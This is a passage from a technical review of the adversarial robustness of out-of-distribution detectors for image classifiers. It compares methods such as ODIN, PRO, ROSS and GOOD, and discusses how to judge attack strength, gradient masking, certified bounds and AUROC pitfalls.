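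| Score | CIFAR-10, ID attacked | CIFAR-10, OOD attacked | CIFAR-100, ID attacked | CIFAR-100, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 27.9% | 3.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| Energy | 20.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| GEN | 26.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On CIFAR-100, energy and softmax confidence do about equally badly when the OOD images are attacked, but energy does much worse when the ID images are attacked. This fits the explanation based on score limits. GEN doesn't fit it, because GEN also has a maximum, which a flat prediction reaches, yet it fails almost as badly as energy. A limit prevents overshooting only if ordinary OOD images already score close to it, and with a hundred classes, they may score well below GEN's maximum. Energy on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit well either, because it has no limits but still shows a gap of 17.6 points. A score's limits seem to be one influence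 among several, and they don't predict the size of a gap.

### Detectors that change the image before scoring it

Some detectors make small changes to each image themselves, before they score it. ODIN, introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, does this in two parts. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a large number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. It also takes one gradient step that raises the highest softmax probability $S$:

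$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right).$$

ODIN then scores the image by the confidence on $\tilde x$. The perturbation has the same form as an OOD-to-ID attack, but ODIN applies it to every image. Liang and colleagues found that it tends to raise confidence more on ID images, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. For one CIFAR-10 network tested on crops from TinyImageNet, the AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%.

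PRO (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*) moves the image in the opposite direction, toward lower confidence. It is based on the observation that small changes can usually lower the confidence of an OOD image more than that of an ID image. In effect, PRO runs a small ID-to-OOD attack on every image it receives. It takes several gradient steps in that direction, scores the original image and the result of each step, and uses the most OOD-like score.

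On clean images from six OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, PRO raised GEN's average AUROC from 90.3% to 91.8%. ODIN scored 86.3% on the same benchmark, lower than plain softmax confidence at 89.8%. Chen, Yeh and colleagues attribute ODIN's lower score to near-OOD images, because ODIN raises confidence on these images while confidence on ID images is already near its maximum.

Stoica and colleagues argue that each method protects against only one attack. PRO lowers confidence, so it should help when an attacker lowers the confidence of ID images. ODIN raises confidence, so it should help when an attacker raises the confidence of OOD images. Their results for PRO on CIFAR-10 are less tidy than that:

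| Budget | GEN, ID attacked | PRO with GEN, ID attacked | GEN, OOD attacked | PRO with GEN, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.0% | 81.8% | 56.9% | 73.0% |
| 4/255 | 52.4% | 71.9% | 24.1% | 41.3% |
| 8/255 | 26.0% | 56.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% |

At 2/255, PRO helps more against attacks on OOD images (16.1 points) than against attacks on ID images (9.8 points). The benefit becomes one-sided only at 8/255, with 30.0 points on the ID side and 7.0 on the OOD side. This may be because a weak attack gives an OOD image confidence that PRO's small steps can undo, while a stronger attack may move the image too far for those steps to bring it back. When the ID images are attacked, PRO also pushes the unattacked OOD images towards higher OOD scores, so the attacked ID images stand out less.

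On CIFAR-100, PRO with GEN gives almost no protection against either attack. At 8/255, it scores 3.7% when ID images are attacked and 3.9% when OOD images are attacked.

The evidence for ODIN is weaker still. Stoica and colleagues' discussion gives ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-100 at 4/255 as 31.36% with ID images attacked and 27.76% with OOD images attacked. Their results table swaps the two figures, and the table's version fits their argument. By the table, ODIN does 9.5 points better than plain softmax confidence when OOD images are attacked and 4.6 points worse when ID images are attacked. But on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, ODIN scores 50.4% with ID images attacked and 25.9% with OOD images attacked, both within two points of softmax confidence, so its step hardly changes the balance between the two attacks there.

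MixDiff, a detector by Lee, Byun and colleagues, changes images without using gradients. It blends the test image with other images, and does the same to known ID images from the predicted class. Suppose the model mistakes a train for a bus. If blending lowers the model's confidence faster for the train than for real buses, MixDiff raises the train's OOD score. MixDiff can use the blended score alone or add it to the ordinary entropy score.

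In the CIFAR-10 test described above, using the MixDiff score alone raised the AUROC from 47.4% to 61.0% with ID images attacked and from 13.8% to 40.3% with OOD images attacked. The gain was larger for attacks on OOD images, but these attacks remained more damaging. The attack losses depended on the prediction for the unblended image, so these figures don't show how MixDiff would perform against an attack on the blended score.

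### How ROSS computes its score

ROSS replaces these directed steps with random noise. It can use any existing score as its base. The procedure below follows the convention of Stoica and colleagues, in which a high base score means ID:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 colour scale (about 25 levels out of 255).
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
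3. Take the median of the 25 scores, $S_{\text{med}}$.
4. Measure how far each score lies from that median, and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, and it is small when the scores are stable.
5. Compare $S_{\text{med}}$ with a gate, $S_{95}$, set so that 95% of held-out ID images have a higher median.
6. If the median is above the gate, add a bonus for stability.

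The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right),$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. Its negative is an OOD score in the sense used elsewhere here.

In an invented example, the gate is 0.6 and two images each have a median of 0.9. The first has a deviation of 0.01, so its final score is 0.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. The second has a deviation of 0.10, so its final score is 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.05. A third image is extremely stable, with a deviation of 0.001, but its median of 0.5 is below the gate, so its score stays at 0.5.

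The gate stops an OOD image from earning a large bonus when the network is consistently unsure about it. With GEN as the base score and CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, dividing the median by the deviation without the gate gave an average AUROC of only 39.0% on clean images, compared with 83.7% for the median alone and 84.7% for the full ROSS score. On CIFAR-100 the bonus made no real difference, with 69.9% for the median and 69.8% for ROSS. ROSS also does somewhat worse on clean images than GEN without any noise, which scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10 in the results of Chen, Yeh and colleagues.

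Under attack, the gain is large. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for four base scores, including fDBD, which estimates how close an image is to the classifier's decision boundaries:

| Base score | Alone, ID attacked | Alone, OOD attacked | With ROSS, ID attacked | With ROSS, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 27.9% | 3.8% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Energy | 20.8% | 3.2% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
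| GEN | 26.0% | 3.5% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| fDBD | 35.5% | 17.9% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

With GEN, ROSS's advantage over PRO at this budget comes almost entirely from attacks on OOD images. At 2/255, PRO is ahead under attacks on ID images, 81.8% to 78.8%.

### Is ROSS equally robust in both directions?

The two figures behind the claim of "symmetric robustness" are close for all four base scores. They are also close on CIFAR-100, where ROSS with GEN scores 43.7% and 43.9%. But both attacks targeted the base score, using its gradient on a single image without noise. ROSS then added noise to each copy, with a standard deviation about three times the attack's budget, and this noise could undo a change designed for the exact original pixels.

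Stoica and colleagues made this choice deliberately, arguing that the base score gives the attacker the most precise gradient and that shifting it far enough will also shift the median. The usual alternative is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random versions of the image. They object that these averages are noisy estimates, and cite a 2022 result by Gao and colleagues that EOT has no advantage over ordinary PGD unless the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.5. They also deny that ROSS merely hides its gradients, and report that attacks without access to the network's internals could not reliably degrade it within 8/255.

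They did try an EOT attack on ROSS itself, on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They take this as support for their choice of attack. It also suggests that the EOT attack was poor, because an attacker targeting ROSS could always submit the images that the ordinary attack had found. The strongest attack on ROSS therefore can't be weaker than the ordinary one. Using more than five copies would have given steadier gradients, and starting from the images already found would have ruled out a weaker result.

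An attack could also target the ROSS bonus for stability, which grows without limit as the deviation approaches zero, so the ROSS scale has no maximum at the ID end. In the invented example, two images with the same median scored 1.05 and 2.4 because one was more stable. Once the median for an OOD image's noisy copies was above the gate, an attack that made their scores more alike could raise the image's ROSS score without raising its base score. It is unknown whether such changes exist within 8/255, but an attack on the base score alone isn't designed to find them.

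Even if stronger attacks left both figures unchanged, an AUROC of 54% to 57% is close to what a detector gets when the scores of attacked images mix with those of the other group. The result for attacks on both sides is missing, but the $z$ rule gives an estimate of less than 1% for PRO with GEN, compared with the earlier estimate of about 23% for ROSS. ROSS therefore probably keeps its lead when both sides are attacked, though it would still put most pairs in the wrong order.

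## Was the detector itself attacked, and hard enough?

Because an AUROC measured under PGD is only an upper limit on the worst case, a weaker attack makes a detector look better.

An attack that works better on ID images than on OOD images, or the reverse, also creates a gap between the two AUROCs that has nothing to do with the detector. Suppose a detector has a clean AUROC of 90%, and the strongest attack on either set of images would lower it to 60%. The attack used on the ID images does lower it to 60%, but the attack used on the OOD images fails on a random 40% of them and leaves those unchanged. The AUROC with the OOD images attacked is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%. The detector seems 12 points better at resisting misses than false alarms, although it is equally vulnerable to both.

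### Attacks on the classifier

The easiest way to run a weak attack is to aim it at the wrong output. The original evaluation of OSAD did this by attacking the classifier's label rather than the detection score. OSAD trains a classifier on attacked ID images, without outliers, and adds layers that remove noise from the features. Its detection AUROC was 81.3% under the label attack but fell to 54.4% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detection score.

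OSAD does provide some robustness. Lyons Keenan and colleagues later retrained it, used GEN as the detection score and attacked its predictions in both directions. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, its AUROC was 74.5% on clean images, 51.8% with the ID images attacked, 54.9% with the OOD images attacked and 33.2% with both attacked. Plain outlier exposure had an AUROC below 1% in all three attacked conditions.

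A label attack is a poor test of false alarms because it often ends with the classifier confident in the wrong label, and a softmax detector gives confident predictions low OOD scores. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a horse 97% confidence, for an OOD score of −0.97. Partway through the attack, "horse" and "deer" might each reach 49%, which would raise the score to −0.49 and could cause a false alarm. But if a strong attack continues until "deer" reaches 99%, the score falls to −0.99, and a false alarm is less likely than it was for the original photograph.

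### When attacked images count as OOD

Some researchers deliberately attack the classifier because they want the detector to catch the altered images. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) ran four label attacks on ID test images and measured how well 16 post-hoc detectors flagged the results. This purpose is reasonable because post-hoc detectors are meant to protect a classifier after deployment, and tampering is one of the threats it faces.

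The AUROC in this protocol is the probability that an attacked ID image scores higher than a clean ID image. The protocol uses no OOD images, such as handwritten fours, so this AUROC can't be a result for any of the four conditions, which all compare ID images with OOD images.

The protocol also reverses what counts as success. In the invented example used earlier, an attack raised the scores of three photographs from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.35, 0.65 and 0.80, which lowered the AUROC against the handwritten digits from 88.9% to 66.7%. This protocol counts the attacked photographs as OOD, and they score higher than the clean ones in eight of nine pairs, so the same attack gives the detector an AUROC of 88.9%. A detector whose scores no attack could change would keep its clean AUROC in all four conditions, but its AUROC under this protocol would be only 50%.

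Lorenz and colleagues' definitions are also in some tension, because they describe attacked ID images as altered ID data, not as data from a completely different distribution, but still count them as the class the detector should flag.

Their results depend heavily on the attack. The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The PGD budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

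| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.6% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 63.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.5% | 79.6% | 99.95% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.7% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 65.1% |

PGD and DeepFool both fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on practically every image, so that doesn't explain why one evades the detector better than the other. The difference probably comes from where each attack stops. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low, so a softmax detector can flag the image. PGD continues until it uses up its budget, which makes the classifier confident in the wrong label.

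The 0.1% for energy also limits how much this attack could hurt the detector in the usual test for false alarms. If we draw a clean ID image, an attacked ID image and a real OOD image at random, replacing the clean image with the attacked one can make a correct ranking wrong only if the attacked image scores higher than the clean one, which happens in about 0.1% of pairs. The label attack could therefore lower the AUROC against real OOD images by at most about 0.1 points, and would more likely raise it.

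Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and found only the two Mahalanobis scores partly successful. Even that partial success doesn't extend to attacks that target the score itself. The direct attack on a vision transformer's Mahalanobis distance, described earlier, lowered the AUROC to 13.6% when applied to ID images.

The more recent *TriScore* uses the same kind of protocol with ten label attacks and four ImageNet networks. Its detector combines an energy score, a measure of how close the prediction is to changing, and a check on whether the prediction survives flipping or cropping the image. Whichever of the three looks most unusual for a given image gets the most weight. Averaged over the ten attacks, its AUROCs and those of the best of the 15 detectors it was compared with were:

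| Network | TriScore | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 60.4% (PRO) |
| RegNet | 72.0% | 71.1% (PRO) |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.1% | 62.0% (GEN) |
| Swin-T | 65.9% | 65.4% (GEN) |

TriScore leads on every network, by between 0.5 and 1.7 points. On real OOD images without an attack, it ranks near the middle, behind seven other detectors on average. The paper limits its claim to attackers who ignore the detector, and reports that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it. Images made only to fool TriScore often fooled energy, softmax confidence and GEN as well.

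Both studies tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a PGD budget of 4/255, and their results can be compared attack by attack:

| Label attack | Softmax, Lorenz and colleagues | Softmax, *TriScore* | Energy, Lorenz and colleagues | Energy, *TriScore* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.5% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepFool | 60.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
| PGD | 4.1% | 57.4% | 0.1% | 49.4% |

The two studies agree to within a point on FGSM, which is PGD reduced to a single step, and to within three points on DeepFool, so the networks and the scoring are probably much the same. On PGD they differ by about 50 points. The two groups must have run PGD differently, perhaps with a different number of steps, step size or rule for stopping the attack once the label changes, and the description "PGD at 4/255" doesn't specify any of these.

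Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. The first is a strong label attack, which excludes FGSM, and they want every new detector tested against at least that. The second adds larger networks and harder datasets than CIFAR-10, and at the third, researchers should plan for an attacker's countermeasures. Only the fourth level includes attacks designed against the detector, such as those that make OOD images look ID, and they don't consider this level the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. Every attacked condition in the four-way protocol belongs to the fourth level, so a detector can do well at the first without being tested against an ID-to-OOD or OOD-to-ID attack.

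### When the gradient vanishes

An attack on the right score can still fail if its search goes badly. For example, PGD needs a gradient to follow, and there may not be one on OOD images.

Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative values with zero. Suppose an OOD image has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and the attack can change each by up to 0.1. A unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$, which is −0.2, so its output is zero. A tiny change to either pixel leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD started from the original image never moves. But changing the pixels to 0.6 and 0.3 is within the budget and gives an output of 0.3. If the classifier's two class outputs differ by four times this value, its confidence could rise from 50% to 77%, even though PGD would find no increase.

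Random starts help the attack find a gradient. In this example, the unit is active at about 19% of the possible starting points, so one random start has about a 19% chance of succeeding and five have about a 65% chance.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein ran into this problem in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) when they attacked OOD images to raise the classifier's confidence. They found that every unit in some layer could be inactive, which makes the network's output constant around the image. They consider this unlikely around ID images if the classifier predicts well. The same PGD code can therefore be a weaker attack on OOD images than on ID images, which would produce the false gap in the opening example.

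Their attack on each OOD image took up to 500 steps, with an automatic step size and five random starts. This wasn't enough on MNIST, where the budget was 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, because a large random change often landed in a flat region. They therefore started within 0.01 of the original image instead. They ran a second attack that began by increasing the image's contrast as far as the budget allowed, because such images were more likely to have a nonzero gradient. This attack undid any step that failed to raise the confidence, then halved the step size.

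Finally, they started attacks on each model from the best images found against all the other models. This mattered most for CEDA, a close relative of outlier exposure, which looked much more robust without these transferred images. They were surprised that outlier exposure behaved quite differently, because the two methods have such similar training objectives. They warned that some of their attacked AUROCs might still be too high.

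The evaluation used the most damaging result from any of the attacks for each image. Taking the lowest AUROC of any single attack instead can make a detector look more robust than it is. For example, a detector might have an AUROC of 90% on clean images and 60% when every OOD image is successfully attacked. If one attack succeeds on a random half of the OOD images and a second succeeds on the other half, each attack alone gives an AUROC of 75%, but taking the worse result for each image gives the correct 60%.

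### More steps and other attacks

The simplest way to check an attack's search is to run it for longer. HALO's combined AUROC fell by just over a point between five and 40 steps, then levelled off. It fell even less when only one side was attacked, from 78.4% to 77.8% for attacks on ID images and from 80.2% to 79.6% for attacks on OOD images. Forty steps are therefore enough for this attack on this detector.

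But a plateau shows only that PGD has stopped making progress, which happens immediately where the gradient is zero. In the two-pixel example, an attack started from the original image gives the same result after five steps as after 5,000. A plateau also doesn't show whether the attack used the right loss.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore tried two attacks that use none of HALO's gradients. In the first, a transfer attack, they made the altered images against ATD and then showed them to HALO. The second, Square Attack, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that move the score in the desired direction. They adapted it to raise or lower entropy and ran it for 1,000 iterations. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset and softmax confidence as the score, HALO's clean AUROC was 85.7%, and the attacks lowered it as follows:

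| Attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD against HALO | 66.0% | 67.9% | 45.5% |
| Images made against ATD | 78.3% | 78.3% | 69.2% |
| Square Attack | 77.4% | 78.4% | 68.6% |

An attacker who can see the gradients should do more damage than one who can't, so if an attack without them does better, the gradients must be misleading. PGD did far more damage than either alternative, and did so again with SVHN as the OOD dataset, so there is no sign that HALO merely hides its gradients. This is good evidence, but it can't show that PGD found the most damaging changes. The three attacks may also succeed on different images, and the published figures don't combine their results image by image.

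The check is less reassuring for the relative Mahalanobis distance, which, as described earlier, Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked only through the softmax prediction. On the same network, averaged over six OOD sets, the results were:

| Score used with HALO | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9% | 76.8% | 78.5% | 61.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 83.2% | 69.7% | 74.4% | 59.6% |

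With the distance score, HALO seems to resist attacks on OOD images better than attacks on ID images, by 4.7 points compared with 1.7 for softmax confidence. When the OOD images are attacked, it loses 8.8 points with the distance score and 11.4 with softmax confidence. Either the distance really is harder to attack through OOD images, or sharpening a prediction is a poor way to bring features closer to a class centre. The figures are consistent with both explanations, so they don't establish that the 4.7-point gap is a property of the score. Testing that would require attacking the distance itself.

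### Proving a lower limit

All these checks can expose a weak attack, but none can prove that an attack is strong. That proof requires a lower bound on the detector's AUROC that holds for every attack within the budget.

GOOD, the training method that Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced, provides such a limit for attacks on OOD images. It uses interval bounds. Instead of following one image through the network, it follows the whole range of values that each pixel could take. Suppose that the inputs to a layer lie between the lower limits $l$ and the upper limits $u$, and that the layer computes $Wz + b$. Splitting the weights into their positive part $W^+$ and negative part $W^-$ gives limits on the output:

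$$\text{upper} = W^+u + W^-l + b, \qquad \text{lower} = W^+l + W^-u + b.$$

A positive weight makes its largest contribution when its input is largest, and a negative weight when its input is smallest. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero, and the calculation continues with the next layer.

In the two-pixel example, $x_1$ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. So $2x_1 - 3x_2$ is at most 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.3 and at least 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.7. After the ReLU the range is 0 to 0.3, so the confidence can't exceed 77% anywhere within the budget. The calculation doesn't use the gradient, which is still zero at the original image.

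For a network with $K$ classes, GOOD computes an upper limit $d_{kl}$ on how far the output for class $k$ can exceed the output for class $l$. The confidence then satisfies

$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_k\, p_k(x+\delta) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-d_{kl}}}.$$

A guaranteed AUROC uses this highest possible confidence for each OOD image and the ordinary confidence for each ID image. The true worst-case AUROC for attacks on OOD images lies between this guaranteed value and the AUROC measured under attack.

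The guarantee can be very loose. If two units both output $x_1$, their difference is always zero, but their separate ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this grow from layer to layer, so an ordinary network usually gets no useful guarantee. GOOD therefore trains the network to keep the upper limit on confidence low for auxiliary outliers. One version does this for all outliers, and another only for the 80% in each batch with the lowest limits, because some outliers look too much like CIFAR-10 images. In the next table, CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, CIFAR-100 is the OOD dataset, and only the OOD images are attacked, with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

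| Method | Clean | Measured under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

For the last detector, the two limits are half a point apart, so the attack must have been almost as strong as possible. Only this kind of result can establish that. Sampling adds a little uncertainty, because the attacks used 1,000 images from each dataset and the guarantees used the full test sets. With SVHN as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, the limits for the same version of GOOD are 98.1% and 98.4%, at a budget three times as large. But with MNIST digits as ID and handwritten letters as OOD, at a budget of 0.3, the limits are 3.3% and 53.8%, so the true figure is still largely unknown.

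Outlier exposure scores at most 11.0% and the 80% version of GOOD at least 42.3%, so this version of GOOD is certainly better against these attacks, however strong the attacker. The limits leave open whether ACET is better than either version of GOOD or much worse. Its guarantee of 0.0% means only that interval bounds can't prove it robust.

The same three researchers later developed another certified detector, ProoD, in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free*.

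GOOD's guarantee limits how far an attack can raise an OOD image's confidence, but not how far an attack can lower an ID image's confidence. Suppose GOOD proves that no attack can raise any OOD image's confidence above 30%, and every clean ID image has a confidence of 95%. The guaranteed AUROC is then 100%. Now suppose an attacker can lower every ID image's confidence to 20%, and unattacked OOD images have a confidence of 25%. The AUROC is still 100% when only the OOD images are attacked, but it could fall to 0% when the ID images are attacked, either alone or together with the OOD images.

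This may be part of why the guarantee reduces accuracy so little. The 80% version of GOOD classifies 90.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. An earlier classifier, trained with interval bounds to keep its labels stable around ID images, classified 71.2% correctly, at a slightly smaller budget. A guarantee for the combined setting would also need a limit on the ID scores, as in the detector of Béthune and colleagues, whose scores can't change by more than the image does.

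### Checks on a published attack

A reader can check most of this from the description of the attack:

- The attack should target the final OOD score through every part of the detector. The attack on ROSS, for instance, left out the added noise.
- The OOD class should contain real OOD images, not attacked ID images.
- Both sides should get the same number of steps and restarts, and a loss that suits the score in that direction.
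- More steps and more random starts should no longer lower the AUROC.
- Transferred and gradient-free attacks should do less damage than PGD. If several attacks are available, the final figure should use the worst result for each image.
- The four AUROCs should respect the order derived earlier, and a larger budget should never raise any of them.

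## Can a detector do well under attack by barely responding to its input?

No attack can lower the AUROC of a detector that gives every input the same score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a detector that flags everything would have an AUROC of 50% in all four conditions, which is better than many of the methods they tested achieved under attack. Such a detector is useless because it can't tell in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

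A constant detector gets 50% because each tie counts half. If $g(x) = c$ for every image, then $g(x+\delta) = c$ too, so every ID-OOD pair is tied before and after any attack. A detector that ignores the image and draws a random score also averages 50%, because either image in a pair is equally likely to get the higher score.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* proposes a "conservative" AUC that gives no credit for ties. A constant detector then gets 0%, but a random one still gets 50%. Using this measure did not change any of the paper's results, because its models produced too few exact ties.

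Many published results are worse than the constant detector's. In the main 2025 comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, 35 of the 42 combinations of method and OOD dataset have a combined AUROC below 50%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, all 35 are below 50%, so a constant detector would have come first in the combined setting on every OOD dataset.

### How training can favour constant scores

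AUROC depends only on the order of scores, so a narrow range of scores doesn't protect a detector from attack. A detector's robustness is trivial when neither an attack nor the real difference between ID and OOD images changes its scores much compared with their ordinary variation.

Adversarial training can push a network towards barely responding to its input. The TRADES penalty for changes in the prediction is zero for a network that makes the same prediction for every image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, illustrates the problem with inputs between 0 and 1. Two classes alternate in strips of width $\varepsilon$, so an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can move any input into the other class. A classifier that is perfect on clean inputs therefore gets every attacked input wrong. A classifier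 that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, which is the best possible result under attack. As the weight on robustness grows, TRADES tends towards this constant classifier.

The example also works for detection, with one class as ID and the other as OOD. A perfect detector gives ID inputs a score of 0 and OOD inputs a score of 1. Its AUROC is 100% on clean inputs and 0% when both sides are attacked. When only one side is attacked, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 50%. The constant detector gets 50% in every setting, so it does worse than the perfect detector on clean inputs, equally well when one side is attacked, and better when both are.

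Real training can go the same way. When Bitterwolf and colleagues added GOOD's loss on outliers all at once, the network collapsed to a flat prediction for every input and never recovered, so they phased the loss in slowly. Even successful training moved some way in this direction. The next table has CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset and a budget of 0.01:

| Share of outliers trained with the guarantee | Clean | OOD attacked |
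|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 54.7% |

The last version has the best AUROC under attack, but only 4.7 points above the constant detector's. It also gave the CIFAR-10 images much lower confidence. This drawback isn't inevitable, since with SVHN as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, training on all outliers with the guarantee gave an AUROC of 99.7% on clean images and 98.4% with the OOD images attacked.

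### When the ranking depends on the condition

Two comparisons by Lyons Keenan and colleagues show how a detector can lose on clean images and win under attack. Both use CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset:

| ID dataset and budget | Detector | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 2/255 | OSAD | 50.7% | 44.1% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 2/255 | HALO | 60.9% | 46.8% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
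| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | TRADES | 65.3% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | HALO | 68.2% | 42.5% | 43.0% | 24.1% |
| any | constant score | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With TinyImageNet as the ID dataset, OSAD barely separates clean ID images from clean OOD images, yet it beats HALO by 4.2 points in the combined setting. Attacking both sides still lowers OSAD's AUROC by 13 points, so it isn't a constant detector, but it started from a much lower clean AUROC than HALO. The $z$ rule predicts combined AUROCs of 37.5% for OSAD and 33% for HALO, which almost exactly match the measured values. The reversal therefore follows from the first three columns, as it did for HAT and TRADES.

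The second reversal has a different cause. TRADES is only 2.9 points behind HALO on clean images and leads by 3.8, 5.0 and 7.8 points in the three attacked conditions, so it is less sensitive to these attacks. But all six attacked AUROCs are below 50%, so a constant detector, which scores 50%, would have beaten both methods in every attacked condition. On the other four OOD datasets, HALO leads TRADES under both one-sided attacks.

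A reversal can also occur between two versions of one method. As described earlier, HALO did better in the combined setting but worse in both one-sided ones when its two robustness weights rose from 3 to 6. At first sight this seems contradictory, because the combined setting uses the same attacks. The $z$ rule removes the contradiction:

$$\Delta z_{\text{both}} = \Delta z_{\text{ID}} + \Delta z_{\text{OOD}} - \Delta z_{\text{clean}}.$$

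The combined $z$ rises if the clean $z$ falls by more than the two one-sided $z$ values fall in total. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 92% on clean images, 77.6% with the ID images attacked and 80.2% with the OOD images attacked. The rule predicts 58% when both are attacked. If a larger weight lowers the clean AUROC to 89% and each one-sided AUROC by one point, the prediction rises to 62%. This is an improvement only if the defender expects attacks on both sides, because the detector is now worse against either attack alone and when there is no attack.

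### A small drop is no merit by itself

ROSS, which scores noisy copies of each image, has a setting that can take it most of the way to a constant detector. Stoica and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the noise, with GEN as the base score and CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The attacked results below are for a budget of 8/255, and the last column is an estimate from the $z$ rule, because they didn't test the combined setting:

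| Noise | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% | 47% |

When the OOD images are attacked, the version with the least noise loses 72.2 points and the version with the most noise loses only 8.4. Stoica and colleagues describe the noisiest version as more robust but worse on clean images, although it started only 8.8 points above the constant detector and ended half a point above it. So much noise hides both the attacker's changes and most of what distinguishes a CIFAR-10 photograph from other images.

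The version with noise of 0.1 loses 30.4 points, more than three times as many as the version with noise of 0.25, but it has the higher AUROC in all three measured conditions. Choosing the detector with the smaller drop would therefore select the worse one. Dividing the attacked AUROC by the clean one has the same flaw, because a constant detector keeps 100% of its clean AUROC.

The estimates for the combined setting are even more misleading, because they rank the four versions in order of noise, with the least useful first. The attacks on ROSS also targeted only the base score, so a stronger attack could lower any of the figures measured under attack.

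### What an AUROC below 50% means

An AUROC below 50% means that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image more often than the reverse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call such a result "of little practical benefit". But a detector with an AUROC below 50% can still beat guessing at some thresholds. In their results with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, SVHN as the OOD dataset and both sides attacked, ATD has an AUROC of 37.6% but an FPR95 of 78.2%. Guessing gives an FPR95 of 95% under either definition of the measure.

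If OOD is the positive class, ATD can catch 95% of the attacked house numbers while wrongly flagging 78.2% of the attacked photographs. Few operators would accept that many false alarms, but it is better than chance, which would flag 95% of the photographs. The area under ATD's ROC curve is still only 37.6%, because the curve is far below the chance line at some other thresholds.

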